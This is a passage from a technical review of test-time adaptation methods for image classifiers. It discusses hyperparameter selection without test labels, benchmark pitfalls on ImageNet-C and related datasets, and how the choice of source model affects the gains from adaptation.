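*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests Tent on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, using five learning rates and one to five gradient steps per batch. The table shows accuracy.

| Learning rate | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 67.2% | 69.6% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| 0.001 | 69.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 73.5% | 73.7% |
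| 0.005 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 63.5% | 33.7% |
| 0.01 | 66.7% | 62.3% | 38.5% | 38.7% | 30.5% |
| 0.05 | 26.7% | 17.5% | 16.9% | 14.5% | 19.4% |

The best combination of settings gets 73.7% accuracy and the worst gets 14.5%, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing. Tuning one setting at a time can give very poor results here. With one step, the best learning rate is 0.005, but keeping that rate and using five steps gives 33.7%.

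Accuracy depends mostly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, which is roughly how far the model moves on each batch. Two steps at 0.0005 and one step at 0.001 both give 69.6%. Five steps at 0.001 give 73.7% and one at 0.005 gives 73.3%, while five steps at 0.01 give 30.5% and one at 0.05 gives 26.7%. Accuracy peaks when the product is near 0.005. It is about 6 points lower when the product is ten times smaller and more than 40 points lower when it is ten times larger, so a rate that is too low is much safer than one that is too high.

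The right rate also changes with the dataset. Niu and colleagues used 0.005 for CIFAR-10 and 0.00025 for ImageNet, a factor of 20. Momentum also affects the step size, because it adds a share of the previous step to the current one. With a momentum of 0.9 and a steady gradient, steps grow to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 times their size without momentum, so the same learning rate can produce very different step sizes in two papers.

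When to reset the model is also a setting. Zhao and colleagues found that MEMO had an ImageNet-C error of 81.3% when they reset the model for every batch and 99.4% when they kept its updates.

### Why labels for each batch would not be enough

Oracle selection means choosing settings with the test labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. Zhao and colleagues found that an obvious version of it makes results worse, even though oracle selection should give the best result a method can reach. For each batch, they let the method take up to 50 gradient steps and saved a copy of the model after every step. They then used the labels to pick the copy with the best accuracy on that batch and started the next batch from it.

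With SHOT on Gaussian noise, accuracy improved over the first several batches and then dropped quickly. Tent and NOTE had the same problem. Suppose a model gets 47 of 64 images right after 3 steps and 48 right after 40. The rule keeps the model from step 40 because of one image, even though the 37 extra steps may have made the model worse on everything outside the batch. The next batch starts from this model, and the rule can then prevent further steps but can't restore the source model.

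In their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues either reset the model after every batch or add a search over combinations of learning rate and step count. Tent's online error on ImageNet-C was then 61.9%, while Niu and colleagues got 57.4% with default settings. The two setups differ in other ways, but an oracle result is only the best among the settings and schedules that somebody tried.

### Selection rules that use no test labels

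Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared ways to choose settings for seven methods: Tent, EATA, SAR, MEMO, LAME, AdaContrast and RMT. AdaContrast and RMT train the network to treat altered copies of an image alike. The study used batches of ten images from five datasets, which were CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C at severity level 5 and three sets of images without artificial corruption. Each method with a learning rate had at least eight settings, from four learning rates with and without momentum, and EATA and SAR had eight more for their own thresholds.

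The table shows the accuracy of the setting that each rule picked.

| Rule for picking a setting | Tent, CIFAR-100-C | Tent, ImageNet-C | EATA, ImageNet-C | AdaContrast, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 53.55% | 17.97% | 17.97% | 17.97% |
| Best accuracy on source data after adaptation | 59.93% | 27.98% | 28.87% | 33.29% |
| Best accuracy on another benchmark | 59.56% | 31.08% | 14.60% | 31.81% |
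| Lowest entropy | 5.32% | 1.52% | 1.96% | 33.29% |
| Most consistent predictions on altered copies | 59.56% | 29.79% | 23.39% | 3.90% |
| Densest groups of similar features | 40.78% | 27.97% | 19.34% | 31.79% |
| Best accuracy on 100 labelled test images | 59.17% | 30.29% | 32.25% | 31.81% |
| Median setting | 54.46% | 28.83% | 18.74% | 18.94% |
| Oracle | 60.16% | 31.37% | 35.98% | 33.29% |

For Tent on CIFAR-100-C, choosing the setting by accuracy on source data gives a result only 0.23 points below the oracle's. Choosing the setting with the lowest entropy gives 5.32% accuracy, 48 points below the source model. Tent works by minimizing entropy, so the lowest-entropy run is the one in which it did this most aggressively, probably until it reached the trivial solution of giving almost every image the same class. Always predicting a single class would score 1% on this dataset, close to the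 5.32% observed. The stream had 150,000 images, or 15,000 gradient steps, which gave the more aggressive settings plenty of time to collapse.

AdaContrast has the opposite problem on ImageNet-C, where the entropy rule picks its best setting and the consistency rule picks one with 3.90% accuracy. Cygert and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a method's settings by a measure it doesn't optimize. They suggest consistency for entropy-based methods and feature density for methods that train on consistency. The resulting accuracy is usually within a few points of the oracle's, but for SAR on CIFAR-100-C, the consistency rule picked a setting with 48.75% accuracy, below the source model's.

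The choice of rule also changes which method looks best. On ImageNet-C, EATA leads Tent by 4.6 points with oracle selection and by 0.9 when settings are chosen by source accuracy. With settings tuned on CIFAR-100-C, it trails Tent by 16.5 points and falls below the source model. In the average over datasets, EATA ranks second and Tent sixth under the oracle, but Tent ranks above EATA under four of the five rules that use no test labels. MEMO moves from fourth to first or second. It resets after every image, so damage from a poor setting doesn't accumulate, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C stays between 22.6% and 25.0% under every rule. It is about ten times slower than the other methods.

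Oracle selection is also biased towards methods with more settings to try, and EATA had 16 while Tent had eight. If settings differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 16 would on average beat the best of eight by about 0.3 points. The advantage grows with the spread between settings.

A hundred labelled test images are enough to identify a collapsed setting easily, but not to separate two good ones, because the 95% margin at 50% accuracy is almost ±10 points. In most cases, the setting chosen with these images was within a point of the oracle's accuracy, but for EATA on ImageNet-C it fell 3.7 points short. Using a small labelled sample breaks the strict definition of test-time adaptation, but it may well be the best option for a real deployment.

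Some systems could run several settings at once and switch between them as a rule's score changes. Cygert and colleagues tried this with SAR and the consistency rule on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, cartoons and other renditions. The rule picked a good run early, but that run's accuracy then declined steadily, and the rule didn't switch to the best run until around batch 1,100.

### How far clean accuracy can guide the choice

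Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, explain why accuracy on clean source data can be a good guide. After adaptation, models with different settings tend to fall on one straight line when their clean accuracy is plotted against their corrupted accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(corrupted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. If the line slopes upward, the setting with the best clean accuracy also has the best corrupted accuracy, so you can find it without test labels.

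Kim and colleagues measured how many points the setting chosen for Tent fell short of the best one. They compared their rule with picking the setting with the lowest entropy and with information maximization, which rewards confident predictions spread over many classes. Camelyon17 is a set of medical images from several hospitals.

| Dataset and setting varied | Lowest entropy | Information maximization | Clean accuracy |
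|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, learning rate | 8.88 | 2.24 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet-C, learning rate | 20.49 | 1.49 | 9.70 |
| ImageNet-C, batch size | 42.31 | 0.99 | 5.61 |
| ImageNet-C, number of steps | 1.94 | 1.25 | 0.30 |
| Camelyon17, learning rate | 48.37 | 46.41 | 1.14 |

Choosing the learning rate by clean accuracy works well on every dataset except ImageNet-C, where the chosen rate gives accuracy 9.70 points below that of the best rate. Kim and colleagues found that models adapted with very small rates, such as 0.00001, depart from the linear trend between clean and corrupted accuracy. This is probably because such a rate barely changes the source model, which then keeps its clean accuracy but gains little under corruption. Selecting by clean accuracy therefore protects against collapse but can result in too little adaptation.

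Information maximization did better on ImageNet-C, probably because the rule rewards balanced classes and the benchmark has the same number of images in every class. On Camelyon17 it was off by 46 points. A rule may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because the benchmark's classes are balanced.

The line can also predict accuracy. Two models' agreement, the share of images on which they predict the same class, needs no labels and follows nearly the same line as their accuracy. One can therefore fit a and b from agreement and use them to estimate accuracy on the corrupted images from clean accuracy. If a is 0.6 and b is −0.2, a clean accuracy of 95% gives 0.6 × 1.64 − 0.2 = 0.78, which corresponds to an accuracy of 78%. On CIFAR-10-C, these estimates were off by less than one point for Tent and ETA. On ImageNet-C they were off by about 4 to 5 points, which is larger than many published differences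 between methods.

Both uses require source data, so they don't suit someone who has only the trained model. They don't need much of it, though, as the estimates stayed nearly as accurate with 5% of the clean data.

### A threshold that fails on ten classes

Some settings fail on a new dataset for reasons that one can work out in advance. One example is EATA's redundancy filter, which on ImageNet lets an image through only if the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities p and the running average m is below 0.05. The similarity is

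cos(p, m) = Σ pₖmₖ / (‖p‖ · ‖m‖)

If m is uniform over C classes, the similarity simplifies to 1 / (√C · ‖p‖). Since ‖p‖ is at most 1, which occurs when the prediction is fully confident, the similarity is at least 1/√C. With 1,000 classes this minimum is 0.03, so confident predictions pass. With ten classes no prediction passes, because the minimum is 0.32, more than six times the threshold.

In practice m is never perfectly even, but a fully confident CIFAR-10 prediction would pass only if its class had less than about 1.6% of m, when an even share is 10%. The filter doesn't apply to the first batch because there is no average yet. After that, almost every image fails. Since m averages predictions only for images that EATA has learned from, it then hardly changes, and the filter keeps rejecting almost every image.

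Guha Majumdar and Saha set EATA's cosine-similarity threshold, which filters out redundant samples, to 0.05 on CIFAR-10-C. Their version of EATA differed from BN adaptation by only 0.09 points on average, and they attribute this to reliability filtering, which removes uncertain predictions. But Niu and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.4 for CIFAR-10. With that value and the same reliability threshold (0.4 ln C), EATA learned from an average of 8,153 of the 10,000 images in each condition. It lowered a ResNet-26's error from 28.4% to 19.7%, compared with 20.2% for Tent.

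The redundancy threshold is therefore a more likely cause than the reliability filter. The run without resets supports this, because Guha Majumdar and Saha's version of EATA scored exactly 86.04% on both blocks of motion blur, as one would expect if its weights had stopped changing.

They also kept the ImageNet penalty weight of 2,000, where Niu and colleagues used 1 for CIFAR-10, so the penalty for moving away from the source weights was 2,000 times as strong. Confirming the cause would require rerunning EATA with the CIFAR-10 values and counting the images that pass each filter. Until then, the near-identical accuracies show how EATA behaves with ImageNet settings on a ten-class dataset, but are weak evidence of how it behaves with suitable settings.

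An evaluator can check both the threshold and the penalty weight without labels. For the threshold, they can count the images that pass it during the first few batches. If almost none pass, the method barely adapts the model. Niu and colleagues chose the penalty weight so that the two parts of the loss would be similar in size, which is just as easy to check on a new dataset.

### Tuning on the held-out corruptions

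The best-supported way to choose settings for ImageNet-C is to tune them with labels on corruptions that don't count towards the result. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) tuned their methods on the four held-out corruptions at all five severity levels, then used the same settings on the 15 test corruptions and on other large datasets. The learning rate and the number of passes over the data mattered most. Entropy minimization and their other main method both collapsed after too many passes, so the stopping point needs tuning too.

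This tuning cut EATA's lead over entropy minimization from 2.3 points to 0.4. For ResNet-50, Rusak and colleagues list an mCE of 53.5% for Tent as published, 51.6% for their own tuned entropy minimization and 51.2% for EATA. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tuned version could make several passes over the images. Still, baselines should be tuned as carefully as the new method they are compared with. Rusak and colleagues criticize AdaContrast on this point, because its published comparison used Tent's default settings on a new dataset.

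The choice of method may not transfer between datasets either. Rusak and colleagues' other main method, robust pseudo-labelling, treats the predicted class as a label but uses a loss that tolerates some wrong labels. It beat entropy minimization by about one point of mCE on the held-out ImageNet-C corruptions but was worse by half a point of error on CIFAR-10-C.

A defensible procedure for a new evaluation has five steps:

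1. Fix the source model, batch size, image order, resets and stream length, and use them for both tuning and testing.
2. Write down the settings to try, with a similar number for every method, including Tent.
3. Run them all on the held-out corruptions and pick the one with the best mean accuracy for each method.
4. Freeze those settings, then run the 15 test corruptions and any other datasets.
5. Report the result for the chosen setting, along with the range and the median over all the settings tried, and label the best of them as an oracle result.

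The last step is to run every setting on the test corruptions too, but only after the choice is final. The results show how much a method's accuracy depends on tuning. For Tent on ImageNet-C in the study by Cygert and colleagues, the median setting gets 28.8% and the oracle setting 31.4%, so half of the settings are within about 2.6 points of the best. For EATA the figures are 18.7% and 36.0%, so its accuracy depends far more on tuning.

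Tuning takes little time. *Tempora* measured 97 milliseconds per batch for Tent. At that speed, one setting takes about 25 minutes on the 20 held-out conditions, and eight settings take less than three and a half hours.

Small departures from this procedure are common. Niu and colleagues compared values for EATA's entropy threshold on Gaussian noise at level 5, a test condition. EATA did well with any value from 0.4 to 0.5 times ln C, so tuning probably helped only a little, but the choice still used test labels. The held-out corruptions also use the same 50,000 photographs as the test corruptions. A stricter evaluator could tune on some photographs and test on the rest, though this would shorten the streams.

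### Where tuned settings still fail

Settings tuned on held-out corruptions are reliable only if the later images resemble those corruptions. Rusak and colleagues used such settings on ImageNet-D, which sorts images by style, and improved most results. But on infographics, the error of a very large network, EfficientNet-L2, rose from 77.9% to 94.3%. The network was wrong about most of these images before adaptation, and it learned from its own predictions. Tuning on the other styles gave worse results overall than tuning on the corruptions.

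Stream length is a more common problem. When Cygert and colleagues ran Tent on the single-length CIFAR-100-C stream, settings taken from another benchmark and the oracle settings gave accuracies 0.6 points apart. When they repeated the stream ten times, the settings from the other benchmark gave 28.68% accuracy and the oracle settings gave 60.36%.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found the same dependence in methods such as CoTTA, which use two copies of the network. The student learns by gradient steps from the teacher's predictions, and after each step the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

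new teacher = β · old teacher + (1 − β) · student

The teacher's averaging coefficient β is usually 0.999. After n steps, the source model's weights make up a fraction βⁿ of the teacher's weights. On a joined ImageNet-C stream of about 11,700 batches, that fraction falls to less than 0.001% with β = 0.999 and to 31% with β = 0.9999. After 20 repetitions of the stream, it is practically zero for both values, so the averaging no longer keeps the teacher close to the source model.

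With CoTTA, β = 0.9999 did better than a fixed teacher (β = 1) over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C, but much worse over 100. Tuning β on 20 repetitions would therefore have led to the wrong value for longer use. Sójka and colleagues recommend fixing the teacher, which leaves one fewer setting to choose. With a simple consistency loss, the fixed teacher gave a mean accuracy of 31.3% over 20 repetitions, compared with 7.9% for β = 0.999.

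Other recent work also tries to make the choice matter less. *Panda* (2025), an add-on for methods such as Tent and SAR, kept their accuracy high over a fairly wide range of learning rates. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), on medical image segmentation, calls for methods that decide for each case whether to update and by how much. It also warns that entropy and consistency, the usual signals for such decisions, fluctuate so much under shift and noise that results become unstable across hospitals.

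An evaluator who wants to run a method for a long time on ImageNet-C can at least tune it on a long stream of the held-out corruptions, as Press and colleagues did to choose RDumb's reset interval. This provides evidence for the chosen settings up to the length of that stream.

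## Choosing the source model and testing beyond ImageNet-C

An accuracy gain depends on both the adaptation method and the source model. On ImageNet-C, BN adaptation raised a plain ResNet-50's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. Schneider and colleagues also tested networks trained to be more robust, and the most robust one gained only 5.1 points. These results date from 2020, when most leading classifiers had BN layers.

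| Source model | Before | After BN adaptation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 39.2% | 50.7% | 11.5 |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 59.8% | 11.4 |
| ANT | 50.4% | 58.0% | 7.6 |
| ANT and stylized images | 52.6% | 58.0% | 5.4 |
| DeepAugment | 52.6% | 61.2% | 8.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1% | 64.5% | 6.4 |
| The same, with ResNeXt-101 | 65.2% | 70.3% | 5.1 |

All but the last of these models are ResNet-50s. ANT trains on difficult noise, which a second network learns to generate. Stylized images are photographs in the style of paintings. DeepAugment distorts images by altering their representation inside another network.

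Networks with the same starting accuracy can gain different amounts from adaptation. Two of the networks start at 52.6%, but one gains 5.4 points and the other 8.6. Adaptation can also change the ranking. ANT is 2.1 points ahead of AugMix before adaptation and 1.8 points behind afterward. Adding stylized images to ANT raises accuracy by 2.2 points without adaptation, but doesn't improve accuracy after adaptation. It's therefore better to compare candidate source models after adapting them.

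A source model can be worth using even if adaptation improves it only slightly. The last network in the table gains the least but is the most accurate after adaptation. Even without adaptation, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix is 7.4 points more accurate than the plain ResNet-50 with adaptation.

### Large-scale pretraining and vision transformers

Pretraining on far more images can eliminate the benefit of BN adaptation. Schneider and colleagues compared versions of ResNeXt-101, some of them pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The table shows mCE, so lower is better.

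| Network | Training | Before | After BN adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet only | 66.6% | 56.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 51.7% | 51.6% |
| Larger ResNeXt-101 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 45.7% | 47.3% |

Schneider and colleagues suggest that training on the large dataset had already led these networks to produce similar channel means and variances for clean and corrupted images. New statistics would then correct little, and they made the larger network's result worse.

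Well-trained networks may still gain from other methods. *Tempora* includes level 5 results for a vision transformer under the same protocol as for ResNet-50. The transformer's means in the next table are calculated from its accuracies on the 15 corruptions.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Gain (points) | Vision transformer | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.2% | – | 55.5% | – |
| NEO | 22.1% | 4.0 | 59.2% | 3.7 |
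| Tent | 42.9% | 24.7 | 60.0% | 4.5 |
| SHOT-IM | 42.4% | 24.3 | 52.8% | −2.7 |
| SAR | 44.1% | 26.0 | 63.8% | 8.3 |
| ETA | 48.4% | 30.2 | 68.4% | 12.9 |
| CMF | 49.1% | 31.0 | 69.0% | 13.5 |

Tent and SHOT-IM are almost equal on ResNet-50, but on the transformer SHOT-IM falls below the source model. Much of this is due to single corruptions. Tent lowered the transformer's accuracy from 65.7% to 2.4% under fog, but raised it by an average of 9.3 points on the other 14 corruptions. SHOT-IM lowered accuracy from 32.6% to 1.6% under contrast. NEO, which subtracts a running mean from the features, raised accuracy under contrast from 32.6% to 58.6%, which accounts for almost half of its gain.

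In percentage points, ETA's gain on the transformer is less than half its gain on ResNet-50. The relative reductions in error are closer, at 37% for ResNet-50 and 29% for the transformer. Much of the difference in points is because ResNet-50 made more errors before adaptation.

The architecture also changes how a method fails. The frozen ResNet-50 in *Tempora* fell to 0.1% accuracy because its BN averages were unreliable. The transformer, which stores no such averages, kept a mean accuracy of 56.2% in a similar test.

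But vision transformers used as source models can start at very different accuracies. At level 5, the transformer that Niu and colleagues used for SAR starts at 29.9%, the one used by Baek and colleagues at 51.0%, and the one in *Tempora* at 55.5%. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025), the source model, probably also a transformer, has an accuracy of 44.2%. Tent raised it by 4.8 points, CoTTA by 1.0 and the paper's own method by 16.4. Differences in training probably explain most of the 26-point range in starting accuracy, which is larger than any of the transformer gains in the last table. An evaluator should therefore name the exact weights file, not just the architecture.

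Models that learn from images and text on the web can also benefit from adaptation. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts a large version of CLIP, one such model, and gets a mean accuracy of 50.44% at level 5. More detailed text descriptions of the classes improved the results further, but adaptation still helped. This large adapted model is still less accurate than the unadapted transformer in *Tempora*, so a larger pretraining dataset doesn't guarantee a better starting point.

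### Augmentation can leave less to adapt

Training on distorted images and adapting at test time recover some of the same accuracy lost to image corruption. To see how the two interact, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10 with five augmentation policies. The policies ranged from no augmentation to AugMix and PixMix, which blends photographs with complex pictures such as fractals. The team saved copies of the model at many points during training, then adapted each one to CIFAR-10-C.

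Training with AugMix or PixMix made networks more robust before adaptation, but adaptation then raised their accuracy only a little. It raised accuracy much more for networks trained with no augmentation or only random crops and flips. This held for both a WideResNet and a small transformer. When fully trained, the AugMix and PixMix networks still had the highest accuracy after adaptation, so the smaller gain is not a reason to drop the augmentation.

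AugMix doesn't always reduce the gain. In the ImageNet-C results from Schneider and colleagues, the AugMix network gained as much from BN adaptation as the plain one. The two studies differ in dataset, network and adaptation protocol, so an augmentation's effect with one method and model may not be the same with another.

A very weak source model is a bad choice too. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy after adaptation rose with the source model's accuracy on corrupted images, and that SHOT could make the weakest models worse. SHOT trains a model on its own predictions, and most of a weak model's predictions are wrong.

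### When training images resemble the test corruptions

Researchers usually remove the exact test corruptions from their training augmentations, but *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that this is not enough. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie trained networks on photographs overlaid with altered copies of themselves. None of the alterations was motion blur, but networks trained with geometric changes, such as shifts, did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images, while colour changes gave no such benefit. Overlaying several shifted copies of an image makes it look blurred.

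To measure the resemblance, they described each image transformation t by the average change it causes in a network's last hidden layer:

f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

Here h(x) is the list of values in that layer for image x. The distance between a set of augmentations A and a corruption C is then

d(A, C) = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average of f(c) over c in C‖

The distance uses the closest augmentation, not the average one, because a network needs only a few similar examples. When the training set mixed images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the images contained it. Across 512 augmentation schemes on CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with brightness among the exceptions.

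If a method does well because its augmentations resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C, it should do worse on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They kept the ten corruptions furthest from ImageNet-C out of 30 new ones, including sparkles and a checkerboard that hides parts of the image. They set the five severity levels so that an ordinary ResNet-50 has about the same mean error on both benchmarks.

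| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement, ImageNet-C (points) | Improvement, ImageNet-C-bar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

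Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images. It matches AugMix on ImageNet-C but loses nearly all of its benefit on the new corruptions, while AugMix keeps more than half of its own. Training on a broad range of distortions therefore gives some general robustness.

Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation. The networks' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points on the new benchmark, so it isn't simply harder. Results still depend heavily on which corruptions are included. Without the checkerboard and one kind of noise, Patch Gaussian's error would be 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% of ordinary training.

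These networks were fixed, but a similar problem can occur during adaptation. Cygert and colleagues point out that AdaContrast, RMT and MEMO alter the test images in ways that overlap with the benchmark's corruptions. RMT applies Gaussian noise and blur, and AdaContrast applies blur and colour changes. A method that teaches the network to give blurred and unblurred copies the same label has an advantage when the test corruption is a blur. MEMO's augmentations leave out the operations closest to ImageNet-C, but the motion blur experiment shows that a less obvious resemblance can also help.

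The overlap may not explain all of a method's lead. With settings chosen by oracle selection, AdaContrast beat Tent by 4.3 points on both CIFAR-100-C and DomainNet-126, which contains different styles of image but no artificial corruptions. To measure the effect directly, an evaluator could rerun the method without the overlapping augmentations, or run it on ImageNet-C-bar.

Mintun and colleagues raise the related problem that the four held-out corruptions used for tuning resemble the 15 test corruptions, so they are a poor test of how a method handles very different kinds of corruption.

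### When the web already contains the corruptions

Many pictures on the web are noisy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images may do well on ImageNet-C because the corruptions are familiar. *LAION-C* reports that searching the web dataset LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions easily turned up similar images.

They also compared the datasets by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which fits a normal distribution to each dataset's image features and computes the distance between the two distributions, much like the Wasserstein distance for BN statistics. The FID from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

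LAION-C has six deliberately artificial distortions, each at five severity levels. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small pictures, and another covers it with stickers. Among nine models with web-scale pretraining, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C but averaged about 10 on other common robustness benchmarks.

Part of that spread comes from the design, because the researchers set the highest level so that either people or a vision transformer could only guess. Low accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the distortions are unfamiliar. The images still contain enough information to classify them, since a very large transformer's mean accuracy rose from 57% to 88% when the researchers trained it on the same distortions.

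However, one of the five networks in the ImageNet-C-bar comparison, a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on weakly labelled web images, had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the dissimilar corruptions. At least for this network, robustness from web images seems to extend beyond the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

A source model that is already familiar with the corruptions starts with higher accuracy, which leaves test-time adaptation fewer errors to correct. A small gain on ImageNet-C could therefore mean that the method is weak or that the model had already learned to handle the corruptions. Testing the same model and method on LAION-C would help to distinguish these explanations, although its accuracies can't be compared with those on ImageNet-C because LAION-C has 16 classes.

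### Natural changes in the images

Some test sets contain uncorrupted photographs or artwork that differ from the training images in other ways. The table shows accuracies from *Tempora* on ImageNet-V2, which has newer photographs, and ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

| Network | Method | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Source model | 63.2% | 36.2% |
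| | BN adaptation | 62.6% | 39.6% |
| | Tent | 62.9% | 42.1% |
| | ETA | 63.1% | 44.5% |
| Vision transformer | Source model | 75.5% | 59.5% |
| | Tent | 75.2% | 62.2% |
| | ETA | 74.6% | 65.6% |
| | SHOT-IM | 72.4% | 52.7% |

ResNet-50 is about 13 points less accurate on ImageNet-V2 than on the original test images, and none of the methods in the table recovers any of that loss. Schneider and colleagues found no systematic shift in the channels' means and variances on ImageNet-V2, so new statistics have nothing to correct.

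The renditions in ImageNet-R differ systematically from photographs, and most methods help. The gains are smaller than on ImageNet-C. With ResNet-50, ETA gained 8.3 points on ImageNet-R and 30.2 on ImageNet-C. One likely reason is that a batch can contain a cartoon, a sculpture and an oil painting, and a single mean doesn't fit all of them.

Robust training doesn't seem to reduce the gain on ImageNet-R. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, BN adaptation lowered the error by 3.9 points for a plain ResNet-50 and by 4.3 points for one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. On ImageNet-C, the robustly trained network gained only about half as much as the plain one. This fits the idea that augmentation and adaptation overlap mainly in how they handle corruptions.

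On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects, the shift varies from image to image. BN adaptation lowered ResNet-50's error only from 78.2% to 76.0%, while a ResNet-50 with group normalization had an error of 70.8% without adaptation.

ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 almost always gets wrong. Schneider and colleagues found that ResNet-50's error on them stayed above 99% after BN adaptation. New normalization statistics can't help if the network relies on misleading features, and minimizing entropy would mostly reinforce wrong answers. *Progressive Conditioned Scale-Shift Recalibration of Self-Attention for Online Test-time Adaptation* (2025) reports that a vision transformer reached 44.5% accuracy with Tent, 45.3% with SAR and 52.1% with the paper's own method. Most of the difference from ResNet-50 probably comes from the source model,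 because the images are especially hard for ResNet-50 but not necessarily for other networks.

### Changed class frequencies and misleading cues

The right way to handle label shift is to adjust the predictions, not the features. Suppose a classifier trained on equally common classes assigns an image probabilities of 0.4 for "frog" and 0.6 for "lizard". If frogs are four times as common as lizards in deployment, the corrected probabilities are proportional to 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the probability of "frog" rises to 0.73. BN adaptation does nearly the opposite, because it removes evidence of the most common class.

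Zhao and colleagues tested this on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images. With a strongly skewed class mix, the source model's error was 7.8%, but it rose to 77.8% with BN adaptation and 76.3% with Tent. With a mildly skewed mix, the error was 6.5% for the source model, 18.2% with BN adaptation and 16.2% with Tent. MEMO had a lower error than the source model in both cases, although they used the test labels to choose its number of steps.

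The training data can be skewed too. In another experiment on CIFAR-10-C, they fitted the network's final layer to training images with a very uneven class mix. When the test images had the same mix, SHOT lowered the error from 12.6% to 5.4%. When all classes were equally common at test time, the source model's error was 76.1%. SHOT lowered it to 67.4%, while BN adaptation and Tent raised it to about 80%. A method that updates the features can't easily correct for a final layer fitted to a different class mix.

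Spurious correlations are harder still. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training pictures of waterbirds have water in the background and most pictures of landbirds have land. A network can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird, which fails for a duck in a forest. The usual score is the error on the worst combination of bird and background. The source model had an error of 29.1%, which BN adaptation raised to 38.1% and T3A lowered to 22.3%. Tent lowered it to 24.2%, but only with settings that Zhao and colleagues chose using the test labels.

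ColoredMNIST is a more extreme case. The task is to sort handwritten digits into two groups, and colour predicts the group in training but usually indicates the wrong one at test time. The source model had an error of 85.6%, much worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Tent's error was 84.3%, and even the best method, test-time training with accumulated updates, had an error of 67.1%. Entropy minimization relies on confident predictions usually being right. Most of the network's predictions here are wrong, so making it more confident in them doesn't help.

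### Why ImageNet-C is still useful

ImageNet-C covers only one kind of shift, but its results are unusually easy to interpret. Each corruption is applied to every photograph at five strengths, so an evaluator can see where a method starts to help or harm, which natural test sets don't allow because they don't control severity. Each corruption is also tested separately, so Tent's collapse on the transformer could be traced to fog, whereas a low score on ObjectNet could come from many differences at once.

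The benchmark's long record also helps evaluators check their setup. Press and colleagues, Cygert and colleagues, and *Tempora* all report an accuracy between 17.9% and 18.2% for an unadapted ResNet-50 at level 5, so a new evaluator who gets 25% knows that their setup differs.

Results on ImageNet-V2 are less consistent. Cygert and colleagues list 58.7% for the unadapted ResNet-50, while *Tempora* lists 63.2%, perhaps because of differences in how the images were cropped or resized. MEMO's best result in the first study is also 63.2%, so its gain of 4.5 points only brings the network up to the unadapted accuracy in *Tempora*. Part of that gain might come from how MEMO crops the images.

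An evaluator can start with ImageNet-C, using a plain ResNet-50 for comparison with earlier work and a stronger network closer to what people would deploy. ImageNet-C-bar is the natural next test because it adds 50 conditions with unfamiliar corruptions and similar average difficulty. ImageNet-R then tests whether the method works on a natural shift, and ImageNet-V2 tests whether it lowers accuracy when there is little to correct. A stream in which classes appear unevenly is worth adding for any method that uses batch statistics or learns from its own predictions.
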